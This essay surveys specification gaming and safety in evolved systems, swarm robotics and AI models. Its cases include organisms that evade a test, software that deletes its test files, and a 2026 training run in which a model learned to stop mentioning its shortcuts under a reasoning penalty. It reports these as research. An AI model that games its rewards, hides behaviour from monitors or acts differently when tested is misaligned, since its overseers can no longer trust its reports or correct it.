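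Thompson had left out the clock on purpose, to see what evolution would do with the physics of the chip, so the result was a success as research, though it would have made a poor product. De Garis had said that an evolved circuit comes without a guarantee. Thompson's score covered only one chip in one room, so it did not favour designs that would work elsewhere. He later tested candidates on several chips under different conditions, which produced more robust circuits.

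*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly rising and falling voltage. Their algorithm connected transistors through a board of programmable switches and scored the output. Some high-scoring circuits instead used the tracks on the board as an aerial, picked up radio waves from a nearby computer, and amplified them. The score depended only on the output voltage, so a circuit could score well by amplifying a wave it had received rather than generating its own.

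Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve. Most robots have only the sensors their designers give them, whereas this board started with none and acquired one. But the board was unreliable as an oscillator, because it would stop working if someone switched off the computer.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims set out to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. Each was made of connected blocks, with a small neural network that turned the joints, and Sims evolved the bodies and the networks together. A creature lived for ten simulated seconds on a surface with gravity and friction, and its fitness was its average speed over the ground. Written out, that is roughly

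fitness = D / T

where D is the horizontal distance the creature covers and T is ten seconds.

Sims hoped to evolve creatures that pushed themselves along with legs or moved like snakes. Instead, tall, rigid creatures that fell over scored best, and some of them somersaulted to travel further.

The formula shows why. A straight tower of height h has its centre of mass halfway up, so when the tower topples, that centre lands about h/2 from the base, and the tower's fitness is h/20 metres per second. Doubling the height doubles the score. Growing taller takes only bigger blocks, while walking better takes joints and a controller that work together. The table compares the scores, in metres per second, of towers and a creature that shuffles along at 0.2 metres per second. The sizes and speeds are made up.

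| Creature | Ten-second trial | Hundred-second trial | Ten-second trial after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffler | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 m tower | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 m tower | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |

A longer trial would help, but a 50-metre tower would still beat the shuffler at 0.25. Sims instead let each creature settle before he began measuring, so a tower had already fallen by the time its movement counted. This addressed the reason the score differed from his intention, which was that a creature could start with stored energy and use it once.

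Fixes like this often leave another loophole. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into towers that stood still. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. Each of these had a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high as the creature turned over. Krcah understood what had happened only when he watched the creatures, because their scores looked like those of excellent jumpers.

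Some evolved systems exploited errors in the simulation. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the physics calculation added up and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier, and almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously soon. They produced a force that would probably have destroyed a real aircraft, but the number was too large for the computer to store. It rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

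GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software, produced a more worrying case. It scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever they were missing. That one random change was enough to ruin the test for the whole population. Selection need not have favoured it, because the other candidates also got full marks and the deletion gave no advantage over them.

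### Playing dead

Charles Ofria, of Michigan State University, works with Avida, a system of self-copying programs in the tradition of Tierra. He wanted to study how organisms become robust against harmful mutations. To do that, he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, which they could do by performing computing tasks that earned them quicker execution. He set up a filter:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and put the mutant in an isolated test environment.
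2. It measured how fast the mutant copied itself there.
3. It deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent, and otherwise let it stay in the population.

Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria was confused until he noticed that the test environment gave every organism the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

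Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. A lineage faced the test only when it mutated, whereas extra speed could help it in every generation. If the trait produced 10 per cent more copies per generation, the survivors would make up for the lost half in about eight generations. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main population and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors, which left no separate test for the organisms to react to.

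A mutation that made an organism stop copying itself when it received a few particular inputs did it almost no harm in normal life and saved it from deletion. The organism didn't have to know that anyone was testing it. The account is Ofria's own recollection and includes no figures for how often this happened, but the mechanism behind each failure is clear.

Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller studied concealment deliberately in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (2009). They evolved small wheeled robots that competed for food in an arena and could see each other's blue lights. The robots soon learned to find the food, and at first they lit up at random. Because successful robots gathered at the food, the blue light was strongest there and led their rivals to it. Robots that gave off less light near food did better, so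 later generations signalled less there.

The robots never stopped signalling altogether. As the light became less informative, they gained less by hiding it, until new mutations restored signalling about as fast as selection removed it. Lehman and colleagues add that some competing robots still lit up at the food but drove behind it, where others couldn't see them. That detail comes from a personal communication, so it deserves less weight than the published result. In other experiments, robots signalled at poison after their competitors had come to treat blue light as a sign of food.

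Mitri and colleagues created the conflict of interest to see what would happen, so the withholding of information was not a failure of the experiment. The result does show that a score for eating, with no term for honesty or secrecy, can produce secrecy when other agents are watching.

### Stories told at conferences

Researchers had mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth, as comic relief in talks or in conversation at conferences. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with their contributors as co-authors. The co-authors include Sims, Ofria, Mitri and Tom Ray but not Thompson, so the paper's account of his circuit is second-hand.

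"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" gives several reasons why so few of the stories had appeared in papers. Surprise is subjective, and the incident usually had no bearing on the research question. Journals also expect a report of the final, successful experiment, without the attempts that came before it. Sims, for example, had already dealt with the tall creatures that fell over instead of walking by the time he presented his walkers.

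Lehman and colleagues call the results creative, meaning original and effective. That definition covers both a falling tower and a robot that Antoine Cully and his team evolved. They wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could exist if the feet never touched the ground, but the search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This is much the same kind of trick as Krcah's pole, but people call Cully's result an invention and Krcah's a bug because only Cully's team could use what the search found.

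The authors had a professional reason to prefer the word "creative". Biologists often told them that digital evolution was only a simulation, and the authors offered the surprises as evidence that it could produce results its programmers had not built in. They also advised colleagues to assume that a fitness function has loopholes, to look for them as an adversary would, and to check how the winning solutions behave. They thought careful supervision mattered most where safety was at stake, and they explicitly connected their cases to AI safety.

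A collection of the best stories can't show how often such surprises happen. The authors suspect that the most common surprise in the field is a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select for and what they selected for, and they suggest a survey to find out. They also warn that each trick looks obvious once explained, so readers underestimate how hard it was to foresee.

Patching usually worked in the end. The researchers who used GenProg changed the tests or banned certain behaviour until they got improved programs. William Punch had less success working with a group of physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They used a well-tested energy model as the score, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the search then found a high-scoring solution that violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.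 The physicists had not thought to exclude such arrangements because no expert would have proposed them.

### The same cases as warnings

Bostrom had already used such cases as warnings in *Superintelligence*, in a discussion of "tool AI", software that only looks for answers and does not act on goals of its own. Some people had proposed it as a safer alternative to an agent. Bostrom described Thompson's circuit, Bird and Layzell's radio, and circuits that responded to whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them. He argued that if a weak search could meet its formal criterion in a way its users had never imagined, a powerful one might return a solution that was dangerous to carry out. It might also begin to plan as an agent does during the search.

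In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of examples of specification gaming, or satisfying a stated objective in a way its author did not intend. The list includes Sims's falling creatures and Ofria's organisms alongside failures of modern machine learning. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote that the same behaviour can be a sign of ingenuity to someone testing a learning algorithm and a failure to someone who wants the task done.

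The cases are strong evidence for step 3 of the superintelligence argument, that people find it hard to state in full what they want. They are weak evidence for step 4, because neither the radio nor the tower planned anything or could have used more resources. The harm was mostly wasted computer time, and an experimenter could stop the run and try again.

Someone who shares Bostrom's worry can reply that the experimenters had to notice the problem before they could fix it. Krcah noticed because he looked at the creatures, and Ofria because he was still recording copying rates outside the test. When a system acts in the world, people may notice a problem only after it has caused harm, and a capable planner could foresee the inspection. None of the anecdotes involves such a planner, but Ofria's case shows that a system can defeat an inspection without planning.

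### Lehman's five problems

In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), Joel Lehman, then at Uber's AI laboratory, examined whether five problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues had described for machine learning in 2016 also arise in evolutionary computation. He borrowed their example of an office-cleaning robot and supposed that its controller had evolved.

| Problem | How the cleaning robot could fail | How it arises in evolutionary computation |
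|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It breaks a vase on the way to a mess | Rarely, because most simulated worlds contain nothing to break |
| Reward hacking | It makes messes so that it can clean them up | Constantly, but researchers patch it and seldom report it |
| Scalable oversight | It hides dirt under a rug because its supervisor only glances at the room | Cheap scores stand in for expensive, accurate ones |
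| Safe exploration | It does damage while learning what to avoid | A mutation can turn a safe controller into an unsafe one |
| Distributional shift | It acts badly in a situation that training never covered | Researchers often test robots only in the situations they evolved in |

Lehman observes that researchers had escaped several of the problems in the right-hand column because they worked in bare simulated worlds, with walls and perhaps a light switch. When they moved a controller to a real robot, they usually kept the room just as bare and watched closely. This helps explain why they could find reward hacking funny. They could not treat it so lightly if robots evolved in an office full of people, where the first bad fitness function might hurt somebody.

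The paper's most frequent remedy is to let people choose which candidates reproduce. A person who sees a tower fall over can refuse to breed from it without writing a rule against falling. But people tire of judging thousands of candidates, so Lehman suggests training a model to imitate their choices. That model is also a fitness function, and a candidate may score well by exploiting its mistakes. People would still have to check the winners, so the problem of oversight remains.

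Lehman also thought evolution could help with safety. An algorithm that searches for many different solutions can also find many different ways to make a system fail. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune had evolved images that meant nothing to people but that a neural network classified with high confidence as familiar objects. Lehman suggested evolving difficult situations for robots in the same way, to find weaknesses before anyone relied on the robots.

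Most safety research assumed a system trained to optimise a stated objective, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to improve its score. Some artificial life systems have no such objective. Lehman didn't know whether safety plans made for systems with an objective would apply to these systems if they ever produced intelligence.

### Control and creativity

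Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone could control a process whose value lies in producing inventions nobody asked for. Clune hoped that an open-ended search might one day produce general intelligence, and he later helped to build the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that modifies its own code.

They distinguish what the experimenter wants (the ideal objective), what the search rewards (the explicit incentives), and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives). Sims wanted walking and rewarded speed, which he intended as a measure of walking. But in an open-ended search, the explicit incentives may have no direct connection to the ideal objective, and the experimenter is guessing that certain conditions will eventually produce something good.

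Their main example is natural evolution, with beneficial general intelligence as its hypothetical ideal objective. Evolution's explicit incentives were only to survive and reproduce, yet it produced people. People pursue food and sex, which helped their ancestors reproduce, but these drives no longer match the incentives that shaped them. People use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

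Ecoffet and colleagues think part of this mismatch is good. People can use reason to question where their desires came from, and most of what they value on reflection, such as love, justice and creativity, would disappear if they organised life around having as many descendants as possible. Safety researchers generally want an agent's goals to match those its designers give it, but the designers of an open-ended search might hope that the agents outgrow the incentives that produced them.

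This is a good reason not to want an agent that always follows a crude score, but a much weaker reason to expect an agent that stops following the score to be benevolent. People judge human values by human standards, so they unsurprisingly approve of the values their own species has ended up with. An evolved machine might reject its original incentives and settle on values people would hate. The paper acknowledges this difficulty, noting that the orthogonality thesis has relatively strong philosophical support. It adds that agents might be more likely to reach human moral conclusions if there are objective moral truths for them to find, though philosophers dispute whether such truths exist.

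Their evidence on control is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations, so people can reshape what evolution has made. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. These examples differ in who controls reproduction, since the fox breeders chose the parents of every generation while the toads bred freely.

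Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. One is to run an open-ended search for a while, copy its state several times, and let each copy continue with different random events. If the copies end up with similar kinds of agents, the outcome is at least partly predictable. Another is to test whether a search can find a chosen set of designs without ever producing good versions of a forbidden set. They also want tools that analyse new designs automatically, because a search might produce a kind of brain that researchers can't interpret with existing methods. All of this work could begin in small systems, before the searches produce anything capable of harm.

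### A penalty on open shortcuts

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced Google's approach to safety and security for the model. A longer Google report on the model, also from October 2026, described a case of concealment in a system trained by gradients. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. A model trained this way can reduce its penalties either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

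Suppose an honest attempt at a difficult task earns an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut reduces its reward by 0.5. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1. As long as the shortcut is rewarded, training pushes the model not to mention it.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11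 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts, though it comes from one small run.

This report, not Google, draws the comparison with Ofria's organisms. Ofria deleted organisms that copied themselves quickly in a test, and Google's training run penalised shortcuts that showed up in writing. In both cases, the sign people were monitoring became less reliable, while the underlying behaviour continued or increased.

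Ofria's organisms behaved differently when they were being tested, but the figures from Google do not show the model doing that. The penalty applied throughout the run, and the model changed how much it wrote about its shortcuts. This was more like Mitri's robots, which kept eating but gave off less light.

The mechanisms also differ. Ofria's filter could only delete existing organisms, and deleting one gave the others no information about how to pass. Stopping in response to the test inputs had to arise by random mutation, and it then spread because the organisms that did it left more descendants. In gradient training, an algorithm estimates how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to a penalised answer and adjusts them all slightly to make such answers less likely. A single model can therefore move towards silence in many small steps, without needing a chance mutation. Training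 does need some silent behaviour to reinforce, and here about one shortcut in nine was silent from the start.

Ofria also could not remove the pressure towards faster copying in Avida, because it came with reproduction itself. Faster copiers spread as they had in Tierra, and he had to keep blocking that tendency. Google's model did not reproduce, and shortcuts spread because the training tasks rewarded them. Engineers can correct a task once they know it has a loophole.

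A developer who never punishes a model for admitting to a shortcut still can't assume that it will admit to one. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks with loopholes and added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. The models learned to exploit the loopholes while writing in their reasoning as if they were solving the problem.

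Developers can still avoid adding to the problem by hiding the reasoning from whatever applies the penalty, as in Google's comparison run. This keeps the reasoning more useful as a warning, much as Ofria's records of the main population were useful because his filter did not act on them. However, the shortcuts will still be rewarded until somebody finds and closes the loopholes.

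## 1998 to 2018: dependable swarms and the duties of robot makers

Researchers who evolved robots and circuits usually found flaws by watching the finished system, then patched them. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, wanted engineers to work out beforehand what could go wrong. He studied swarms, groups of simple robots that have no leader and respond only to what they sense nearby. *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (2004), which he wrote with Harper and Nembrini, proposed combining swarm research with the methods engineers already used for safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill people.

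No single robot's program specifies a swarm's overall behaviour, so an inspector can't find it by reading the code. Winfield's group argued that swarms could still be dependable. In its view, systems with emergent behaviour should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex systems, though it admitted that most of the necessary tools did not exist yet.

### Six faults and five behaviours

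Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, tried a standard method called failure mode and effect analysis. The engineer lists every fault that could occur, however unlikely, and works out how each would affect everything the system must do. No formal procedure guarantees a complete list, so compiling one takes what Winfield and Nembrini called "extreme brainstorming".

The robots in their swarm had to find a beacon and surround it, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. Every robot kept broadcasting a short radio message, and any robot that began to lose contact with its neighbours turned round, which kept the group together even in open space. The table shows how each fault would affect the swarm if it occurred in a few of the robots.

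| Fault | Staying together; keeping up a radio network | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles; surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors fail | No effect | Serious | Serious |
| Radio fails | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Obstacle sensors fail | No effect | No effect | Minor |
| Beacon sensor fails | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Control system fails | Minor | Serious | Serious |
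| Everything fails | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Two of the columns cover two behaviours each, so there are 30 combinations, of which 6 are serious, 9 minor and 15 harmless. A robot that has failed completely is harmless because the others steer round it. A robot with broken motors and a working radio is much worse, because it still counts as a member of the group. The others are slow to leave it behind, so it holds the swarm in place.

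The count makes the swarm look safer than it was, because Winfield and Nembrini expected the motors to be the part most likely to fail, and a swarm can't surround anything if it can't travel. They recommended giving robots some way to isolate a partly broken neighbour, but still concluded that a swarm's tolerance of faults "comes for free".

### A broken robot that the others would not leave

Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013) tested the problem on ten e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots. They sensed each other by infrared instead of radio. Each robot avoided any other that came too close, and turned towards the centre of the group after 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything. Robots with a clear view of the beacon stayed slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in shadow did. The front robots therefore edged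 away from those behind, which followed to stay with the group, and the swarm drifted towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. No single robot could tell which way the beacon lay, and the effect needed at least five robots.

Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled some of the robots and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each kind of failure. If a broken robot had not slowed the swarm at all, the average would have been 328 seconds. With one dead robot it was 387 seconds, a difference small enough to be chance. With one robot whose motors had failed but whose infrared still worked, it was 879 seconds. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs, and in the other six up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

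A bigger swarm makes this worse. Its width grows with the square root of the number of robots, N, and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time it needs to get clear is proportional to N:

time to get clear = half the width / speed = 87.9 seconds × N

A larger swarm also has more failures per hour, so the number of new failures during one escape grows roughly with the square of N. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, and that the swarm copes as long as no more than a tenth of its robots have failed. Their formula gives these values.

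| Robots | Minutes to get clear | Failures expected in that time | Failures the swarm can take | Chance that it copes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 | 17.3 | 8 | Under 1% |

Longer-lasting robots make a swarm much more reliable. A swarm of 70 robots that last 24 hours on average is about as reliable as a swarm of 20 that last eight.

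The exact figures are not very reliable, because in the model every failure is the anchoring kind, the one-tenth limit for swarms of ten also applies to much larger ones, and the eight-hour figure comes from a study of other robots. Still, as Bjerknes and Winfield point out, one counterexample is enough to refute the belief that swarms are robust and scalable by default.

The 1989 case for sending many cheap rovers to other planets relied on the small chance that all of them would fail. This assumes that one working robot is enough and that a broken one does not hinder the rest. The argument may well still hold for rovers that explore separately, but the e-pucks met neither condition because they needed each other to move at all.

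Bjerknes and Winfield suggested something like an immune system, in which robots detect and isolate failed neighbours. Millard's *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016) agreed that adding robots can't solve the problem, and explored using internal models to detect faults in other robots. A swarm that can isolate a broken member can also isolate a healthy one by mistake, much as Joy objected to Drexler's artificial immune system, though on a smaller scale. The problem of faulty robots was still holding back practical use in 2025. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) treats active fault tolerance as essential, and proposes dealing with worn robots before they fail. This worked at least as well as reacting to failures in almost all the cases tested.

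### Why Edmonds and Bryson wanted experiments

Winfield's group also hoped to specify a swarm's emergent behaviour in formal logic and perhaps prove it correct. Bruce Edmonds, who worked on social simulation at Manchester Metropolitan University, and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, doubted that such proofs could carry much of the load. In 2004 Edmonds and Bryson, in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, argued that no general procedure can check whether a program meets its specification. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop:

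1. Number all programs and all inputs. For any limit n, some finite table gives the right answer, "stops" or "runs forever", for the first n programs on the first n inputs.
2. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program meets any given specification.
3. Someone could then write out every possible table of that size and run the checker on each until it found the correct one. For n = 3 there are nine yes-or-no entries, and so 512 tables.
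4. To find out whether a particular program stops, they would only need to choose n large enough and look up the answer. Turing proved that no program can do this for every case, so the checker cannot exist.

Edmonds and Bryson described agents that can only hand tokens to each other and test whether an agent's store is empty, and showed that a group of them can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Many questions about such groups therefore have no general method of solution. A swarm may thus be hard to analyse even if each robot follows only a few rules.

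The proof rules out a checker that works for every program, but not a proof about one particular program, so it is less damaging to formal methods than it looks. In 2009 engineers finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The paper's stronger argument is that people adapt to a new system once they have it, so the goals its designers wrote down may soon be out of date. A program that detects fraud, for example, changes the kinds of fraud that people attempt. A perfect proof would then guarantee that the system meets the wrong goals, which was Wiener's worry about purposes.

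Edmonds and Bryson concluded that a designer's intention is only a hypothesis about what a system will do, and for a complex system probably a false one. They wanted programmers to publish testable predictions with their code, and to record the conditions and number of runs for each test. Others could then see where they could rely on the code, and test it themselves before using it anywhere else.

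Developers of large AI models now depend on testing much as Edmonds and Bryson recommended, but for a more basic reason. Nobody designs the internal workings of a trained neural network line by line, so there is usually no detailed design to check. Tests support only limited conclusions, however. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests in a row, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, provided the tests resemble what users ask for. At a million uses a day, that still allows nearly 3,000 daily failures.

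Testing also works only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Edmonds and Bryson took natural science as their model, where this is rarely a problem, since a spacecraft alloy doesn't behave differently because it is in a laboratory. Ofria's organisms did behave differently in his test environment, and they passed the test. Edmonds and Bryson were right that experiment is necessary, but repeating the same test isn't enough when a system can recognise that it is being tested.

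### Arkin's governor for armed robots

In 1998, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published a standard textbook on behaviour-based robotics. In the following decade, the US Army funded his work on a component that would stop an armed robot from breaking the laws of war. He called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the robot's behaviours and its weapons, and he thought engineers could add it even to a purely reactive robot.

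When the behaviours produce a command to attack, the governor processes it as follows:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital.
2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's orders. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It checks whether at least one order requires the attack, and blocks it if none does.
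4. It searches through the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. If even the best option would do too much harm for the target's military value, it blocks the attack.

Arkin and his colleagues tried this on a simulated drone whose ordinary behaviour was to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on the list of protected cultural sites. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed the drone to drop a bomb where it would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

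Arkin's design improves on the subsumption architecture by placing the governor last, so that no behaviour can send an attack command around it. In the subsumption architecture, a designer could let a higher layer suppress a safety reflex. Arkin's design also makes at least some rules explicit, so a lawyer could read and dispute them, which nobody could do with Herbert's wiring.

The main objection is that the governor can apply its rules only to the scene as its sensors and software interpret it. Watt's governor turned with the engine and so responded to its actual speed, whereas Arkin's depends on software that has already decided whether a group of people are soldiers or mourners. If that software labels a wedding party in an open field as soldiers, the rules against harming civilians will not protect the guests. Arkin's group stated explicitly that they were assuming this problem would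 be solved. By 2008, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was arguing that robots could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants.

Another difficulty is that somebody has to decide how close to a hospital is too close and how many deaths a convoy is worth. The demonstration used hypothetical values. Arkin's design could enforce a commander's decisions on these questions, but the commander had to make them. His procedure also required somebody to accept responsibility before the robot could use lethal force.

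### Robot A and the hole

Arkin's tests took place in simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots even limited moral principles, and one of them was Winfield's own. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an e-puck robot, named A after Asimov, that predicted what would happen to itself and to others before it acted. Other e-pucks, H and H2, stood in for people. They could avoid obstacles but could not detect a virtual hole in the floor, 60 centimetres square.

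Every half second, a program called the consequence engine simulated A's possible next moves. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could test up to 30 moves in each half second, looking ten seconds ahead for each. Normally the program favoured moves that took A to its destination without letting it fall into the hole. If it predicted that another robot would fall in, it gave more weight to moves that brought A towards that robot. The other robot's ordinary obstacle avoidance would then turn it away from the hole.

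When A had only one robot to save, it succeeded in all the runs that Winfield and colleagues show. They then sent H and H2 towards the hole at the same time, from equal distances. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one robot in about 58 per cent and both in 9 per cent. That works out at 3 runs in which it saved both, 16 in which it saved only one, and 14 in which it saved neither.

A's failures came from a missing tie-break, although its dithering made a good story about a robot paralysed by a moral dilemma. In the run that Winfield and colleagues describe in detail, A had no reason to choose one robot over the other, so it tried to reach both and got to neither in time. Its controller kept no memory and made the choice afresh every half second. A did better in other runs because the robots never started at quite the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them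 first. A rule that kept A heading for whichever robot it had first turned towards would probably have saved one robot much more often.

Robot A relied heavily on outside help. Cameras around the arena tracked every robot, a laptop ran the simulation, and the researchers had programmed the position of the hole in advance. The experiment still marked a change of direction from Brooks's work. Brooks had built robots without a model of the world, and Kirsh had replied that creatures without concepts could not guard against dangers they did not yet sense. Winfield's team brought back a model to guard against such dangers, but ran it in parallel with the robot's ordinary controller, which could work without it.

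On Robohub, a robotics website, the builders described the engine as a governor that tells the robot "what not to do". This slightly understates the engine's role, because marking down every move but one has the same effect as choosing that move, and in these experiments the engine sent A on rescues.

Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst later built a robot that predicted which button a person was about to press in a game and waved its arms to point out the right one. By changing how the robot valued the outcomes, they easily made it compete with the person or mislead her. This is a small working example of the orthogonality thesis, since the robot's predictive part was equally useful for helping and for cheating. Winfield and Vanderelst concluded that engineering could not prevent such misuse and that laws would have to.

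### Bryson on owners and makers

Bryson thought that talk of ethical robots put responsibility in the wrong place. She had worked on a humanoid robot in Brooks's laboratory in the 1990s, and was puzzled when people felt they had moral obligations to it. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she described the robot as a nice piece of scrap. Her first papers about this attracted little notice, so she chose a title that would attract more.

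In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that people should not describe robots as persons or hold them legally or morally responsible for anything. She reasoned that people own robots completely and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how the robots will acquire their intelligence. Treating a robot as a person therefore lets its makers escape blame, and diverts attention and money from actual people. In slides for a 2013 panel, she wrote that by slaves she meant "servants we own". The word still caused trouble because slaves in history were people, and she was arguing that robots are not.

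Bryson thought that people decide, rather than discover, whether machines deserve moral consideration, because people design both the machines and the moral codes. Her paper *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* concludes, "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." Langton had worried about switching off artificial life, and Brooks about the welfare of robots with feelings. Her answer to both was that nobody should build machines that raise these worries.

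In September 2010 two UK research councils, one for engineering and one for the humanities, brought together a group that included Bryson and Winfield. The group drew up five principles of robotics, addressed to people rather than to robots as Asimov's laws had been. They can be paraphrased as follows:

- People should not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
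- Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Makers should not use a robot's appearance of feeling to exploit vulnerable people.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The national security exception covers the machines that Farmer and Belin had feared most, as well as Arkin's armed robots. The principles are sensible for household and factory robots. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test its products, and it can't excuse itself by saying the robot made its own decision.

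But naming the person responsible for a system doesn't give that person control over it. A court convicted the student who released the 1988 internet worm, but only after the damage was done. The prospect of punishment can make people careful, but it can't stop something already spreading, and it works badly when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. The same problem applies to Bryson's claim that people determine a robot's goals by deciding how it acquires its intelligence. Ofria decided how his organisms would evolve and owned the computer they ran on, yet they got past his filter twice.

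Bryson's own earlier work with Edmonds contains the same reply. They wrote that a system able to cope with unforeseen circumstances can generally also behave in unforeseen ways, and that programmers must give up "the illusion that we can fully understand our own code". In *Artificial intelligence can scientists stop negative outcomes*, she objected to talk of AI taking over, but accepted that builders of safe systems sometimes make mistakes and that nobody can guarantee that they won't.

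Bryson could still answer the objection by saying that makers have a duty not to release anything they can't control. This would extend her argument against building machines that people would owe something to. But such a duty is much stricter than liability for harm, and a maker would need to recognise that a system was uncontrollable before releasing it. De Garis and Moravec would add that competitors will build such a system anyway.

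### Winfield's five conditions

Winfield rejected the superintelligence argument in two newspaper articles in 2014. In *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (Winfield, 2014), he replied to people who expected ever-cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity. The Guardian summarised his view on its topic page *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, saying that people needed to be cautious but "can maintain control". Winfield listed five things that would all have to happen for machines to overwhelm humanity. People would have to build an AI equal to a human, it would have to understand fully how it worked, and it would have to use that understanding to make itself superintelligent. It would then have to start consuming resources, by accident or from malice, and people would have to fail to switch it off. He thought this improbable, though not impossible.

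A conclusion becomes less likely as it depends on more conditions. If five independent conditions each have a 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is about 3 per cent, or 33 per cent if each has an 80 per cent chance. But these conditions are not independent. If instrumental convergence is right, a superintelligent machine would probably seek resources and resist being switched off, so once the first three conditions were met, the last two would do little to reduce the risk. The second condition is also stricter than necessary, because a machine could improve AI by trial and error without fully understanding itself, just as evolution improved brains without understanding them.

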